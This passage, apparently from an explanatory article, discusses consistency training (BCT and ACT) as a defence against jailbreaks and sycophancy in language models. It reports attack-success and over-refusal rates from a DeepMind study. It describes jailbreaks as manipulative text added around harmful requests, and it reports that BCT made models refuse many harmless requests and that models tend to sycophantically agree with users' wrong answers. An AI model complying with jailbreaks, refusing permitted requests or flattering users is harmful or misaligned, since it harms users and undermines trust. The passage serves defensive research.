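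Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the target and doesn't search for a worst case. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions at Google DeepMind. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work and has three steps:

1. Give the original model a plain prompt and record its response.
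2. Add irrelevant or manipulative text to the prompt.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the longer prompt.

In symbols, it minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where θ₀ is the weights before this training. Averaged over the possible responses y, this loss equals KL(p_θ₀(·|x_clean) ‖ p_θ(·|x_wrapped)) plus a constant. It therefore has the same form as the VAT penalty, with two differences. People or programs write the added text in advance, so training doesn't search for the worst perturbation, and the target comes from the original model instead of the current one.

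The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), compares hidden states instead of responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

The average covers every layer l and the positions t at the end of the prompt where the two versions have identical text. So ACT trains the model to process the shared ending as if the added text weren't there.

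The two losses change a model in different ways. In an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's smaller models, ACT kept the hidden states for the two prompts close but hardly reduced BCT's loss. BCT made the responses more similar but moved the hidden states further apart, so similar outputs don't require similar internal states.

### Fewer successful attacks, more refusals

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered after the jailbreak text was added. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. They tested the trained models on other harmful requests, using some kinds of jailbreak from training and some new ones. They also tested them on harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

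The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack columns give the share of harmful requests the model answered, and the last two columns give the share of harmless requests it answered. DPO trains the model to prefer its response to the plain prompt over its response to the manipulated one.

| Training method | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | Harmless XSTest requests | Harmless WildJailbreak requests |
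|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Responses from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but it made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. The increase in refusals on XSTest is less certain, because that test has only 86 requests and the margins of error overlap. With ACT, the model answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests than with BCT, but ACT stopped far fewer attacks. Using both gave about the same result as BCT alone.

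The training data may explain why BCT causes so many refusals. Every manipulated prompt in the data has a refusal as its target, so the model can reduce its loss by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. This resembles label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the answer. BCT lowered the answer rate by 25 points on the WildJailbreak requests, which are harmless but written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with about 12 points on XSTest.

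Irpan and colleagues did not train the models on harmless requests that look harmful, paired with proper answers, which is the usual remedy for unnecessary refusals. They left out these examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce the problem. The figures also depend on how they chose the training settings, since other BCT settings stopped fewer attacks and caused fewer refusals. Both test sets of harmless requests deliberately include borderline cases, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would be refused.

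The effect on general ability varied by model. After jailbreak training with BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The untrained model scored 90.3% in the paper's other set of experiments, so the training lowered the score by almost five points if the researchers ran the test the same way both times. By the same comparison, Gemma 3 4B stayed at 65.9% and Gemma 3 27B rose from 81.4% to 82.7%.

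The defence also worked better on some models than on others. BCT reduced successful ClearHarm attacks from 54.4% to 2.1% on Gemma 2 2B, but only from 88.8% to 33.7% on Gemma 3 4B. Training Gemma 3 4B on an older model's refusals lowered the rate much further, to 3.9%, though the model then answered fewer of the harmless requests.

An automated judge, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each response as a refusal or as harmful help. On a sample chosen to include difficult cases, the researchers agreed with 91% of its harmful classifications but only 79% of its refusal classifications, so the refusal figures are less reliable.

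Irpan and colleagues say that latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires an adversarial search that consistency training avoids. They didn't test this method, so their experiments can't show whether it would have stopped more attacks, caused fewer refusals or preserved more general ability than consistency training. They also used fixed sets of prompts in their tests. An attacker who adapted to the trained model might succeed more often, just as AutoAttack found weaknesses in image classifiers that earlier attacks had missed.

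### When are two requests the same?

For images, a small perturbation radius roughly defines "the same input", but text has no equivalent. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because removing one word from "the film was not good" reverses its meaning, while adding several paragraphs of role-play around a harmful request can leave the request unchanged.

Edits meant to preserve a sentence's meaning often fail to. *Adversarial GLUE* discarded about 30–40% of the automatically altered sentences that had passed earlier filters because people disagreed about the right label, and another 20–30% because the change in meaning had changed the label. A model that gives a different answer to such a sentence may be right.

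A radius in embedding space doesn't solve the problem, because a small ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word. A jailbreak also adds new words, which a perturbation of the existing embeddings can't do. So a certificate for such a radius wouldn't guarantee safety against jailbreaks. Robustness within the ball might still help against real attacks, but that has to be tested with real text.

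In consistency training, people decide which differences the model should ignore by choosing example prompts and the text added to them, rather than by setting a radius. The examples can include long additions that no small perturbation could represent, but they don't clearly define which inputs are protected. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might also learn to ignore details that matter.

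The two methods for image classifiers also differ in whether the training target is a label or the model's own output. This difference carries over to text more directly, but it had little effect in the jailbreak experiments because Irpan and colleagues kept only the examples in which the model had refused the plain request. The model's own response was therefore also the one a human labeller would have wanted. The two objectives for images likewise coincide when the classifier is already certain of the right answer. If the examples were not filtered for refusals, consistency training could teach a model to answer harmful requests more reliably.

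The difference is clearer in their experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They asked multiple-choice questions and added a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer. After BCT, Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions rose from 81.4% to 82.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the suggested answer on 89.2% of questions, up from 86.0%, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1%.

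The training here includes questions that the model gets wrong even when the user gives no opinion. On those questions, consistency training teaches the model to repeat its mistake whatever the user suggests, while training with correct labels would teach it the right answer.
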